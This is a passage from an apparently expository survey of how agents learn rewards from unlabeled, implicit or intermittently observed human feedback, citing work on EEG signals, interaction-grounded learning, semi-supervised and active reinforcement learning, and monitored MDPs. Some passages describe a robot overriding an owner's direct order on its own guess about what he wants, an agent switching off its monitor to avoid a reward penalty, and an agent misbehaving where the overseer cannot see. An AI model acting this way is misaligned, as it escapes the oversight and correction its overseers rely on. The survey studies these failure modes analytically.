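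The definition refers to what is best for the real overseer because an informed version of her would have different needs. In one example from the paper, Steve buys a security robot to film his enemy Bill breaking in. A masked burglar arrives, clearly too tall to be Bill. Steve, watching from home, orders the robot to move forward and punishes it for hiding. If it obeys, the burglar will probably steal it, and the film will be useless against Bill, so an informed Steve would want it to stay hidden. But suppose Steve will only discover that the burglar wasn't Bill if the robot moves, and he cares more about knowing this than about keeping the robot. An informed Steve would already know, but he would agree that the real Steve needs to see the film.

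This standard lets a robot disregard a direct order and a heavy punishment based on its own guess about what its overseer doesn't know. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that the guess may be wrong (the burglar could be Bill's accomplice, for instance) and that no measurement can confirm success. They reply, correctly, that any robot in an unpredictable world has to act on guesses. But a robot with a bad theory of its overseer could dismiss the feedback that should correct the theory.

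There are also errors that no feedback can correct. Two different combinations of an objective and an account of what the signals mean may predict exactly the same signals but call for different actions. The learner can then choose between them only by their prior probabilities. Work on brain signals shows how such combinations arise.

### Brain signals without labels

When people watch a device make a wrong move, their brains respond differently from when it moves correctly. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect the difference. A computer normally needs a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes to learn to distinguish one person's two responses. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that skips this session.

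The learner starts with a world model and a list of possible tasks that includes the right one. It knows that every signal means either "correct" or "wrong", but not which signals mean which. For each task, it works out the best action in every situation. It then labels each past signal "correct" if it had just taken the best action for that task, and "wrong" otherwise. Similar signals should get the same label under the right task and a mix of labels under a wrong one.

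Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. Its overseer wants the robot to reach the left end, the middle or the right end, and she makes a high or a low sound after each move. The table shows the label that each goal implies.

| Move | Sound | Goal: left end | Goal: middle | Goal: right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | High | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
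| 4 to 5 | Low | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 to 3 | High | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 to 1 | Low | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the middle goal gives each sound a single meaning, so the robot learns the goal and the code at the same time.

Brain signals are too noisy for such a clean result, so Grizou and colleagues score consistency statistically. For each task, the learner trains a classifier on all but one of the labelled signals, checks how well it predicts the one left out, and repeats this for every signal. It assumes the person misjudges 10% of actions. It settles on a task when that task has more than 90% of the combined score in a pairwise comparison with each other task.

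The method fails when two tasks are mirror images. Suppose the overseer in the corridor wants the robot at either the left end or the right end, and the robot hears a high sound whenever it moves right and a low one whenever it moves left. The goal is on the right if the high sound means "correct" and on the left if it means "wrong". Both readings fit the sounds, so the robot cannot learn which is true, however long it moves back and forth.

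Grizou and colleagues show how a different layout can resolve the ambiguity. In a T-shaped world with a possible goal at each end of the bar, moving up the stem is correct for both goals and moving down is wrong for both, so the robot can learn from these moves what the signals mean but not where the goal is. It can then identify the goal from moves along the bar. Because the robot needs both kinds of evidence, it has to plan which signals to collect. It favours actions for which the expected signal differs most across the tasks that are still plausible.

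The researchers tested this on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible goals, where no move had the same label for every goal. A robot that always pursued the most probable goal rarely gathered enough evidence to identify one. Planning that accounted for uncertainty about both the goal and the signals worked better than planning that accounted only for uncertainty about the goal. With artificial signals that even a calibrated classifier would classify correctly less than 60% of the time, the learner reached no conclusion within 500 steps.

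The researchers then used EEG signals from an earlier experiment in which people had watched a device move towards or away from a target. With the clearest recordings, which a calibrated classifier would classify correctly more than 90% of the time, the learner completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps. It always identified the first task correctly. On the same recordings, learners calibrated conventionally on 200 to 400 examples identified the first task correctly in only about three-quarters of runs. Part of this gap may arise because the calibrated classifiers stopped learning after calibration.

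In one run with somewhat noisier signals, the new method identified one task at step 85 and another at step 134, when a 400-step calibration would have been only a third complete. After settling on a task, the learner uses it to label all the past signals and keeps those labels for whichever task comes next, which is Cederborg and Oudeyer's mechanism in practice. A mistake about the first task would therefore carry wrong labels into all the later tasks. Recorded signals can't show how a live person would react to such a mistake, and Grizou and colleagues point out that people may change their signals when they think a machine has misunderstood them.

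### A hidden reward behind the feedback

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the demanding requirement of a complete list of possible tasks with assumptions about how feedback arises. In each round, the learner sees a *context*, such as a picture, and chooses an action. The action earns a hidden reward of 0 or 1, and the learner sees only a *feedback vector*, a list of numbers that might encode a gesture, a tone of voice or a brain scan.

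In the main experiment, the context was a picture of a handwritten digit, and the action was a guess at which digit it showed. The learner received a picture of a handwritten 1 after a right guess and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one, but it was not told what either picture meant.

The central assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once the hidden reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action. For example, an overseer who fits this assumption says "yes" in the same way whatever she is approving.

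The learner searches for a policy and a *decoder* together. The decoder turns each piece of feedback into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the reward. Maximising the decoded reward alone would not work, because a decoder that always gave 1 would get a perfect score. The learner therefore maximises the difference between the decoded reward of its policy and that of a policy it knows to be bad, such as random guessing. Under conditional independence, this difference equals

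(V(policy) − V(random)) × (D₁ − D₀)

V is a policy's true average reward. D₁ is the decoder's average output when the hidden reward is 1, and D₀ is its average output when the hidden reward is 0. The learner can't observe either bracket, but it can calculate the whole difference from the feedback. As long as D₁ is greater than D₀, a policy with a higher V also gets a higher score.

The product of two negative brackets is also positive, so a decoder that mistakes approval for disapproval could score well if paired with a policy that always fails. Which reading scores higher depends on how often random actions succeed. The table gives the best score for each reading, assuming that some policy always succeeds, another always fails and a perfect decoder exists.

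| Success rate of random actions | Correct reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ten possible answers) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% (two possible answers) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% (most actions acceptable) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With ten digits the correct reading wins easily, but with two possible answers the readings tie. Xie and colleagues therefore require random actions to do badly enough for the correct reading to win. In effect, the learner treats the signal that random behaviour rarely produces as the good one. The last row of the table shows what could happen if this requirement fails. If an overseer likes 80% of what a random robot does, the robot would mistake her approval for disapproval. It would then seek out the few things she dislikes, and would do so more confidently with more data.

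The digit experiment met the requirement. Xie and colleagues trained three learners on 60,000 examples and repeated the experiment 16 times. On average, a learner that saw the correct answer for every picture was right 90.6% of the time. One that saw only the true reward for its own guess reached 85.6%, and one that saw only the feedback pictures reached 82.2%. Hiding the reward lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs.

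In this experiment, the learner could have solved much of the problem by sorting the feedback pictures into two groups. To show that sorting isn't enough in general, Xie and colleagues describe ten environments, each with its own "yes" digit. A right guess produces a picture of that digit, and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine at random. If the learner guesses at random, each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in every environment, so the learner can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means "yes". It has to relate them to the contexts and its own actions.

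### When approval depends on the action or the person

A person's feedback often reflects what the learner did as well as whether it was right. If a computer guesses which number someone has in mind and shows them a 7, their brain activity will reflect both the sight of the 7 and their judgement of whether it is right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows feedback to depend on both the action and the reward, but still requires it to be independent of the context once those two are known.

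The 2021 method can fail badly in this situation. Suppose ten numbers are arranged in a circle, each equally likely to be the right answer. A wrong guess returns the guessed number, and a right guess returns the next number in the circle. Perfect guessing and random guessing both produce all ten numbers equally often as feedback, so the perfect policy scores 0 with any decoder. Always guessing 1, with a decoder that treats the number 1 as approval, scores 0.8 despite being right only one time in ten.

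For each action, the newer method takes the occasions when the learner chose that action and looks for a function of the context and a function of the feedback that vary together as strongly as possible. With the action fixed, only the reward can connect context and feedback, so the two functions separate successes from failures. They don't show which is which, because a world with every reward reversed would produce the same feedback. To identify the successes, the learner has to know for each action whether a baseline policy, such as random choice, succeeds more than half the time or less when it takes that action.

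Xie and colleagues turned 271 classification datasets into tasks of this kind, with feedback that contained both the action and the reward. The new method was right 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 15.7% for the 2021 method and 58.0% for a learner that was given the reward. Its average rose to 50.1% on the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, so it seems to need a lot of data. They also simulated brain scans of a person thinking of one of three numbers. The new method identified the number 89% of the time with little noise in the feedback and 64% with more, while the 2021 method stayed at about 33%, no better than chance.

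*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) keeps the original assumption but adds a way to enforce it during learning. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) instead lets feedback depend on the context, which can include who the user is. Two people may react differently to a recommendation they like equally well, so a single decoder for both would be wrong about at least one of them.

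The personalised method infers the action from the feedback that followed it. Suppose that one of five actions succeeds 90% of the time, the other four each succeed 10% of the time, and the learner chooses among them at random. The good action then accounts for 69% of all successes but only 3% of failures, while each of the others accounts for 24% of failures. Feedback that follows a success therefore identifies the action much more reliably than feedback that follows a failure. The learner can use this difference to recognise each user's approval separately, even if one user's approval looks like another's disapproval.

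The resulting estimate of reward is deliberately cautious. It counts a success only if the learner took the action that the feedback points to, so a lucky success with a poor action counts as zero. The estimate therefore undervalues poor policies but is roughly right for the best one.

All these methods deal with single decisions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the personalised method to tasks with several steps and one signal at the end, such as a conversation that the user judges by its final answer. The learner first learns to reach each possible final state reliably, because it can't decode feedback from states it rarely visits. It then learns to decode the feedback and uses the decoded rewards to improve its policy.

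In one test, a three-step task, the feedback equalled the reward in 70% of episodes and was its exact opposite in the other 30%, depending on the context. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average hidden reward was close to 0.7, compared with a best possible 0.729. In another test, on two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, the average reward reached 0.95 out of a possible 1. A language model wrote the wrong replies for that test, such as bookings with incorrect details. These may have been easier to tell from the right replies than a real assistant's mistakes would be.

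Tasks with several steps also create a new problem, because a conversation may reach a point where every available reply is equally good or equally bad, such as when the assistant can only give some version of "I don't know". The feedback then follows the same pattern whichever reply the learner chooses, so the learner gains no information by trying to infer the action from the feedback. Zhang and colleagues require the designer to set the value of such an ending in advance, and suggest 0 for uninformative answers. The learner will then steer conversations away from an honest "I don't know" even if some users would prefer it to a guess, and their feedback can't correct the value the designer set.

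## Learning from episodes in which no reward is shown

The learners in the last section received feedback after every attempt but had to work out what it meant. Many overseers instead give clear rewards in some episodes and none in others. If the agent knows which episodes are which, it doesn't need to work out what a missing reward means, but it still has to act well in the episodes without rewards.

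Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in May 2016 as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward in *labelled* episodes but not in *unlabelled* ones, and its performance counts in both. In one variant, labels arrive at random, perhaps in one episode out of ten. In the other, the agent requests labels and tries to use as few as possible.

Like silence from a balanced trainer, a missing reward is no evidence about the objective when labels arrive at random. The agent can still use an unlabelled episode to improve its world model and learn which situations it will face. For example, a robot that has only earned rewards for clearing away cups can learn from an unlabelled evening what happens when a full saucepan tips. But it has to infer from the labelled episodes with cups whether its overseer wants the saucepan moved at all.

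### The cost of careful judgement

Christiano cared about this problem mainly because of cost. A computer can score a video game almost for free, but having a person carefully judge one episode may cost far more than running the agent. If judging an episode costs ten times as much as running it, judging every episode makes training eleven times as expensive, while judging one in a hundred adds only 10%.

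Developers who lack the resources for careful judgement may use a *proxy reward*, which is quick to compute but may differ from the objective. Christiano preferred to define the task by the careful judgement and give the agent the proxy only as a hint. His *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, argues that training methods with more human involvement tend to be better for keeping AI under control. Such methods are practical only if the agent learns a lot from each piece of feedback.

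One reader of his posts on designing rewards worried that a few evaluations would contain too little information to identify the true reward. A rough calculation supports this worry. A label of "success" or "failure" carries at most one bit of information, so 20 labels can distinguish at most about a million objectives. If the agent already succeeds in 95% of episodes, a label on a randomly chosen episode carries only about 0.29 bits, and 20 of them can distinguish about 50 objectives. The agent's prior must supply the remaining information, unless the agent can request labels for episodes whose outcome is less certain.

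Another doubt was whether such an agent could compete with one trained on a simple score. An agent can learn a simple score accurately and check many possible actions against it. Predicting a complicated overseer takes more of the agent's capacity, so it can check fewer actions. Christiano had remarked earlier in the discussion that even a tenfold slowdown might be better than giving up reinforcement learning, but he was talking about the expense of the overseer's judgements, so the remark doesn't settle whether the agent would find equally good actions. Another concern was that training might favour behaviour that happens to exploit a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Semi-supervised learning doesn't prevent this, because it spreads her mistakes to the unlabelled episodes.

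### Past successes as demonstrations

Later in 2016, Finn, Yu and colleagues, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they described as the first practical algorithm for the problem. They divided the world into settings where someone can measure the reward, such as a laboratory, and a wider range of settings where nobody can, rather than labelling random episodes. The reward function is the same in all of these settings. For a self-driving car, rewards might be measured on a closed course but not on city streets.

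Their method, *semi-supervised skill generalization* (S3G), works as follows:

1. The agent learns a policy in the labelled settings by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a bonus for varied behaviour.
2. It records how this policy behaves there and treats the records as demonstrations.
3. It acts in the unlabelled settings and records that behaviour too.
4. It adjusts a reward model so that the demonstrations score well compared with the other recorded behaviour.
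5. It improves its policy for the unlabelled settings using the reward model, then returns to step 3.

Step 4 resembles *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The behaviour usually comes from a human expert, but here it comes from the agent's own earlier training. The method applies the earlier formula for choosing among options, with β = 1, to whole courses of behaviour:

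P(behaviour) = exp(R(behaviour)) / Z

where R is the total reward that the behaviour earns, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible behaviours. Suppose there are only two, reaching the goal and getting stuck, and the agent reached the goal in 90% of its demonstrations. The best-fitting reward for reaching the goal is then higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A real robot has far too many possible behaviours to add up, so S3G estimates Z from the recorded ones.

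In step 4, the original rewards influence the inferred objective only through the behaviour they produced, so if the agent picked up a pointless habit in the laboratory, the reward model may learn to reward that habit.

Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three alternatives in simulated robot tasks. One kept the policy from the labelled settings unchanged. *Reward regression* trained a reward model to predict the visible rewards, then used its predictions to train a policy in the unlabelled settings. The last had access to the true reward in every setting. The table shows success rates across conditions that covered both labelled and unlabelled settings.

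| Task | Labelled | Unlabelled | Unchanged policy | Reward regression | S3G | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | Height 0.2 | Height 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Move a two-jointed arm to a target | Mass up to 70 | Mass up to 7,000 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump over a wall | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In another version of the arm task, the robot had to find the target in a camera image, and the unlabelled settings had a wider range of target positions. S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92% and again did better than reward regression.

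In the obstacle and arm tasks in the table, reward regression did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. It had as many trials as S3G, so a lack of experience can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that its reward model never changed after training on the labelled settings. If the model overestimates the reward for an unfamiliar situation, the policy learns to seek that situation out. Under S3G, the same behaviour would appear in the next batch of records, and step 4 would lower its reward. However, S3G may also lower the reward for good behaviour that looks unlike past successes, such as a new route needed only when the obstacle is higher.

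S3G also beat the agent with the true reward in two of these tasks, although it can't have known the objective better. Finn and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward was easier to learn from because it gave the agent more guidance along the way. The success rates therefore reflect how easy a reward is to learn from as well as how accurate it is. They are also averages over only three runs, so S3G's six-point lead over reward regression in the jumping task is weak evidence.

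### Filling in the missing rewards

Despite these results, reward regression has become a common approach because it is simple. Developers fill in the missing rewards with the reward model's predictions and train the policy as if these were real rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a related approach to teach agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, covering less than 1% of each agent's interactions with its environment.

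In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) studied how few labels this approach needs. Their agent learned to control a simulated robot arm from about 8,000 recorded episodes per task, without further practice. The true reward was 1 at each step where the arm had completed the task and 0 otherwise. The researchers hid almost all of these rewards and used the rest to simulate two kinds of human label. An *episode label* meant that the arm succeeded at some point, while *step labels* gave the reward at every step of an episode.

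| Task | Episodes with an episode label | Episodes with step labels | Extra episodes for checking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insert an object | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide an object | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack a banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

The agent used either the episode labels or the step labels. In both cases, the researchers also labelled the extra episodes in the last column to choose among candidate reward models. With step labels, choosing a model took more labelled episodes than training it.

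The best method for step labels kept the labels it had and gave every step of every unlabelled episode a reward of 0. Some of those zeros are wrong, since many unlabelled episodes also succeeded. But episodes ended 20 steps after a success, so in an episode where the arm succeeded at step 180, a reward of 0 is right for 90% of the steps.

Even with the wrong zeros, the model can still predict a higher reward for success than for failure. Suppose successful steps make up 10% of the steps in labelled episodes and 5% in unlabelled ones, and training gives the two sets equal weight. The best-fitting prediction is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.67, for a successful step instead of 1, and 0 for an unsuccessful step. The ranking fails for any way of succeeding that appears only in the unlabelled episodes, because its predicted reward would also be 0.

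With this method, the arm performed almost as well as it did with the true rewards, and using eight times as many step labels made almost no difference. An agent that copied the successful episodes reached only a third to two-thirds of the score it could get with true rewards.

Episode labels don't show when the arm succeeded, so Konyushkova and colleagues started by guessing a reward of 0 up to a certain step in each successful episode and 1 after it. They then split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, used each model to relabel the other half, and repeated the process. This method also came close to the true rewards in several cases, so 200 to 400 episode labels could replace step labels for 16 to 47 episodes.

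These results depend on how the agent uses the predicted rewards. The study's main learning algorithm mostly imitated recorded actions and used the rewards to decide which ones to imitate. When the researchers replaced it with an algorithm that doesn't stay close to the recorded actions, the arm learned nothing useful from the predicted rewards, although that algorithm had scored reasonably well on two tasks with the true rewards. The researchers offer the difference in how closely the algorithms follow the recorded actions only as an intuitive explanation, but it fits the earlier failure of reward regression. A policy that can search more freely for high predicted rewards is more likely to find errors in the predictions.

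*Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) applies similar techniques to rewards that are sparse rather than hidden. The agent sees every reward but treats zeros as missing. When a classifier matches a step with high confidence to an earlier one that earned points, the agent replaces the zero with that earlier reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, the agent's best score was nearly twice that of a comparison method. But the original zeros were accurate, so the new values are only hints, and maximising them could lead the agent away from what the game rewards.

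### Maths questions without an answer key

The same problem arises when language models learn to solve maths questions. A *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's outputs, normally compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Questions are easy to collect, but reliable answers can be expensive, especially in specialised fields such as medicine.

A common substitute for an answer key is *majority voting*. The model answers a question several times, and the grader treats the most common answer as correct. This works if the model is usually right. But suppose five of its eight answers are 12, three are 15, and the correct answer is 15. The grader then rewards the five wrong answers, which makes the model more likely to answer 12 again.

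*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of questions with known answers to decide which majority votes to trust. During training, it tracks the share of correct answers to each labelled question and the share of answers to each unlabelled question that agree with the majority. It then trains only on the unlabelled questions whose share changes over time most like the average for labelled questions.

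They tested this on a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows its average score on six maths tests.

| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best of four methods | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, majority voting | 39.2% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
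| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

A model trained with TraPO on 4,000 labels did about as well as one trained without it on 45,000, although the model with 45,000 labels still scored higher on two of the six tests. Adding majority voting to the first 1,000 labels brought no improvement, so the benefit came from choosing which guesses to trust. This choice can go wrong, because agreement can also rise when a model becomes surer of a wrong answer. On average it worked well, and the model did over 40% better on the tenth of unlabelled questions that best matched the labelled ones than on the tenth that matched them worst.

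More recent work combines these ideas. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims using a seven-part reward. Three parts need a correct verdict, and for unlabelled claims the method replaces one of them with a version based on the model's own majority verdict. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects unlabelled questions for a human to answer, a modern form of Christiano's requested labels.

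### When filled-in rewards mislead

Filling in rewards becomes riskier when the unlabelled situations differ from the labelled ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by combining 1,000 labelled maths questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. With the labelled questions alone, the model scored 39.4% in maths and 52.1% on tests in other subjects. Adding the unlabelled questions with majority voting lowered these scores to 35.2% and 45.8%. Three other simple ways of filling in the rewards also lowered the maths score. TraPO raised the scores to 41.0% and 56.9%, close to the 41.9% and 57.8% the model reached when all 2,000 questions had labels.

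In that experiment, the goal in every subject was still a correct answer. A household robot may face a harder change, in which the goal itself differs from room to room. If it has earned rewards for stacking things neatly in the living room, its reward model may predict a high reward for stacking the papers on its overseer's desk, even though she had spread them out in a particular order. More unlabelled practice at the desk would only make the robot better at stacking papers.

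Filling in missing rewards can also fail when the situations are all alike, if the chance of a label depends on the reward. Suppose a robot completes 100 episodes and succeeds in 50. Its overseer labels 80% of the successes, because she enjoys praising it, but only 20% of the failures. The robot therefore sees labels for 40 successes and 10 failures. If it assumes that she chose which episodes to label at random, it will conclude that it also succeeded in 80% of the unlabelled episodes, but it actually succeeded in only 20% of them.

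A correct feedback model would fix this error, but the robot can't learn one from these labels alone. The expected counts would be the same 40 successes, 10 failures and 50 missing labels if the robot had succeeded in 80 episodes and she had labelled half of all episodes at random.

The labels in the robot-arm study weren't random either, because Konyushkova and colleagues took them only from successful episodes. With episode labels, they selected each success with a probability of one in 16. If half of all episodes succeed, the formula from the tidying example gives an unlabelled episode a 48% chance of being a success, so a missing label is only very weak evidence of failure. The more serious problem was that a reward model trained only on the labelled episodes had no failed attempts to learn from. Policies trained with such a model sometimes did no better than copying, and even with eight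 times as many step labels, they seldom did as well as policies trained with the method that also used unlabelled episodes.

An overseer can detect both problems by labelling a small random sample of the episodes she would otherwise leave unlabelled. In the example with 100 episodes, ten such labels would probably show about two successes rather than eight. The extra episodes that Konyushkova and colleagues used to choose their reward models served this purpose, since they came from the unlabelled data. The overseer must be able to judge any episode when asked, so she cannot use this check if she is away or if nobody can observe the reward.

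## Acting well when the overseer is away or can never be asked

An overseer who can judge any episode on request still has to spend time doing so. *Active reinforcement learning* accounts for that time with a penalty. In the paper of that name, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that chooses an action at each step and decides whether to see its reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus a fixed penalty, c, for each reward it sees.

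### Paying to see a reward

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, in which doctors charge £5,000 to assess each patient. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good. Another assessment might help show which is better, but at some point the expected benefit no longer covers the fee.

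Asking the overseer improves later choices, so its value depends on how many choices remain. Suppose a robot makes its overseer's breakfast. Porridge is worth 0.6 to her. An omelette is worth 1 if she likes eggs and 0 if she doesn't, and the robot considers both equally likely. Asking her subtracts 1 from the robot's total. If the robot never asks, it should always make porridge. If it makes an omelette on the first morning and asks, it can expect 0.5 − 1 that day and an average of 0.8 on every later day, because it will then know which breakfast she prefers. Over n mornings, asking gains 0.2n − 1.3 compared with never asking, so it is worthwhile only if at least seven mornings remain. Making an omelette without asking would be pointless, because it is worth less on average than porridge and the robot would learn nothing from it.

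In a repeated choice like this one, an agent that skips a question faces the same uncertainty the next day, with less time to use the answer. The best strategy is therefore to ask questions at the start and then stop for good.

Standard methods of exploration can't find this strategy. An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain rewards are high and plans as if it knew them, so it has no reason to ask about them. *Thompson sampling* fails for the same reason, because it draws one plausible set of rewards at random and plans as if it were true. An agent that learns only by trial and error finds that every action is worth c less when it asks, so it learns not to ask.

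Calculating the value of one more answer doesn't solve the problem either. A single answer seldom changes which option looks best, so the calculation often gives a value near zero even when ten answers would be well worth requesting. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers in a row it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. Their agent keeps asking while that many answers would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to the option that currently looks best. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it adapted better to different costs per answer.

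With a world model, an agent can tell which answers could affect its choices. If a robot has to cross the same hallway whatever it does next, the reward for crossing can't change its plan and isn't worth asking about. The agent can also learn how the world works without asking the overseer anything, and only then decide what to ask.

Schulze and Evans built a planner, BAMCP++, that simulates many possible futures, including what the agent would learn from each answer. On 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, it earned an average of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple learner that asked about each action the first few times it took that action. But on a longer task, with 50 episodes of five steps, the planner earned 32.9 and the simple learner 42.9. Asking is worthwhile only if the agent uses the answer well for a long time afterwards, and few simulated futures include such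 a long run of good decisions.

### A monitor separate from the task

In active reinforcement learning, the overseer answers whenever the agent accepts a penalty for asking. A real overseer may be away at work, or the robot may have to go to the room she is in to ask her. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) covers such cases by splitting the agent's world into two parts.

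The *environment* is an ordinary MDP. The *monitor* determines which of the environment's rewards the agent sees. It has its own states, such as whether the overseer is at home, and its own actions, such as calling her. It has its own rewards too, which might include a penalty for interrupting her. Events in the environment can change the monitor's state, as when a robot walks into a room with a camera.

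At each step, the environment produces a reward and the monitor passes on a *proxy reward*. In the usual version of the model, the proxy is either the true reward or the marker ⊥, for "unobserved". The agent has to maximise

the discounted sum of (environment reward + monitor reward)

although it sees only the proxy in place of the environment reward.

The central assumption is that the monitor affects which rewards the agent sees but never which rewards its behaviour deserves. If a robot spills water while its overseer is out, it gets no complaint, but the spill is as bad as it would have been in front of her. Parisi and colleagues considered treating her complaint as a delayed reward instead, which the robot would receive when she came home and found the wet floor. But the water may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill it only where she won't look.

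This assumption about the overseer can be false. Suppose she wants the robot to vacuum only while she is out, because of the noise. If the robot's model of the task leaves out her presence, it will infer from her complaints that it should never vacuum. The model can include her presence in the environment's state as well as the monitor's, but if she is the only monitor, the robot will never see a reward for vacuuming while she is out.

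Parisi and colleagues compared ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine squares, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and some squares gave a penalty of 10. The agent could look at its reward for a step by taking a penalty of 0.2. An agent that counted ⊥ as 0 walked across the penalty squares without looking at its reward, and looked only on the step that reached the goal. An agent that ignored every step with a ⊥ learned to look on every step. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, this second agent moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

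The method that worked in every version was a reward model that depended only on the environment. It averaged the rewards seen for each action in each square and used that average whether or not anyone was watching, much as the methods in the last section filled in missing rewards. Parisi and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, the agent can sometimes see each action's reward, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

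In the version with the button, each monitored step reduced the robot's reward by 0.2, so the best policy switched monitoring off on the way to the goal. An overseer who wants to keep checking on a robot would have to set the monitor's rewards differently, because a robot that has learned the task gains nothing from being watched.

### Tasks the agent cannot tell apart

An agent may never see some rewards, for example because the overseer is never at home in the evening or a sensor doesn't cover the whole garden. To define what the agent can still achieve, Parisi and colleagues call two monitored tasks *indistinguishable* if they would produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent did. A task is *solvable* if at least one policy is best for every task indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise.

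By this definition, a task can be solvable even if a reward is hidden. If the robot has to cross the hallway, the best policy is the same whatever the reward for crossing. A hidden reward matters when the robot could choose to seek or avoid it. The extreme case is a *hopeless* task, in which the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards, for example because the monitor always shows ⊥.

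For unsolvable tasks that are not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues propose a *minimax* rule. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest possible total reward across the indistinguishable tasks is highest. In practice, it gives every reward that can never be seen the lowest possible value and then plans as usual.

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that has three ways to go, pictured here as doors. The right door leads to a snake and the upper one to gold. The left door leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never learns which, even after going through it. The table uses the values from one of their experiments, where the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1.

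| Door | If the left door hides a snake | If it hides treasure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Under the minimax rule, the agent picks the gold. If the left door hides a snake, the agent is 10.1 better off each time than if it had chosen that door. If the door hides treasure, the agent is 0.9 worse off each time, or 90 over 100 choices, and it will never discover its loss.

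Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on the probability of treasure, which the minimax rule doesn't use. An agent that maximised its expected reward would take the left door if that probability were above about 92%. At 99%, the left door would be worth 0.89 on average, almost nine times as much as the gold. An agent therefore gives up a lot by following the minimax rule if it has good evidence from elsewhere about what lies behind such doors. Without that evidence, it has no probability from which to calculate an expected reward.

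The rule also depends on the lowest reward the designer considers possible. Suppose the agent can stay where it is and earn 0, and the path to the gold carries a 1% risk of accidentally going through the left door. If the lowest possible reward is −1, going to the gold is worth about 0.09 in the worst case, so the agent goes. If it is −100, the trip is worth about −0.9, so the agent stays.

### Searching for rewards that may not be visible

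An agent can't apply the minimax rule from the start because it doesn't know which rewards are permanently hidden and which are just hard to see. If it assumes the worst too early, it will avoid places where it could have learned that it was wrong, but if it stays optimistic, it will keep returning to places that never show a reward. *Monitored MBIE-EB*, an algorithm that Kazemipour and colleagues published in 2025, addresses both problems.

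It learns separate estimates of the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions. It adds a bonus to each estimate proportional to 1/√N, where N is the amount of relevant experience, so the bonus after 100 observations is a tenth of the bonus after one. For the environment's rewards, N counts only the times the agent saw the reward. Because the counts are separate, the agent can know a room's layout well while still being unsure what its overseer wants there.

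If an action's reward never appears, N stays at zero and the action's bonus never shrinks. The algorithm therefore replaces the estimate and bonus for any reward it has never seen with the lowest possible reward. Once it sees the reward, even a single time, it switches that action back to the optimistic estimate.

To keep this pessimism from ending the search too soon, the agent spends some episodes only on looking for rewards it has never seen. In these episodes it ignores the task and favours actions whose rewards might still become visible. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, it takes the highest plausible chance of success to be

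1 − exp(−b/n)

where b sets how persistent it is. With b = 3, this chance is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest. The number of search episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, and the agent spends the rest on the task.

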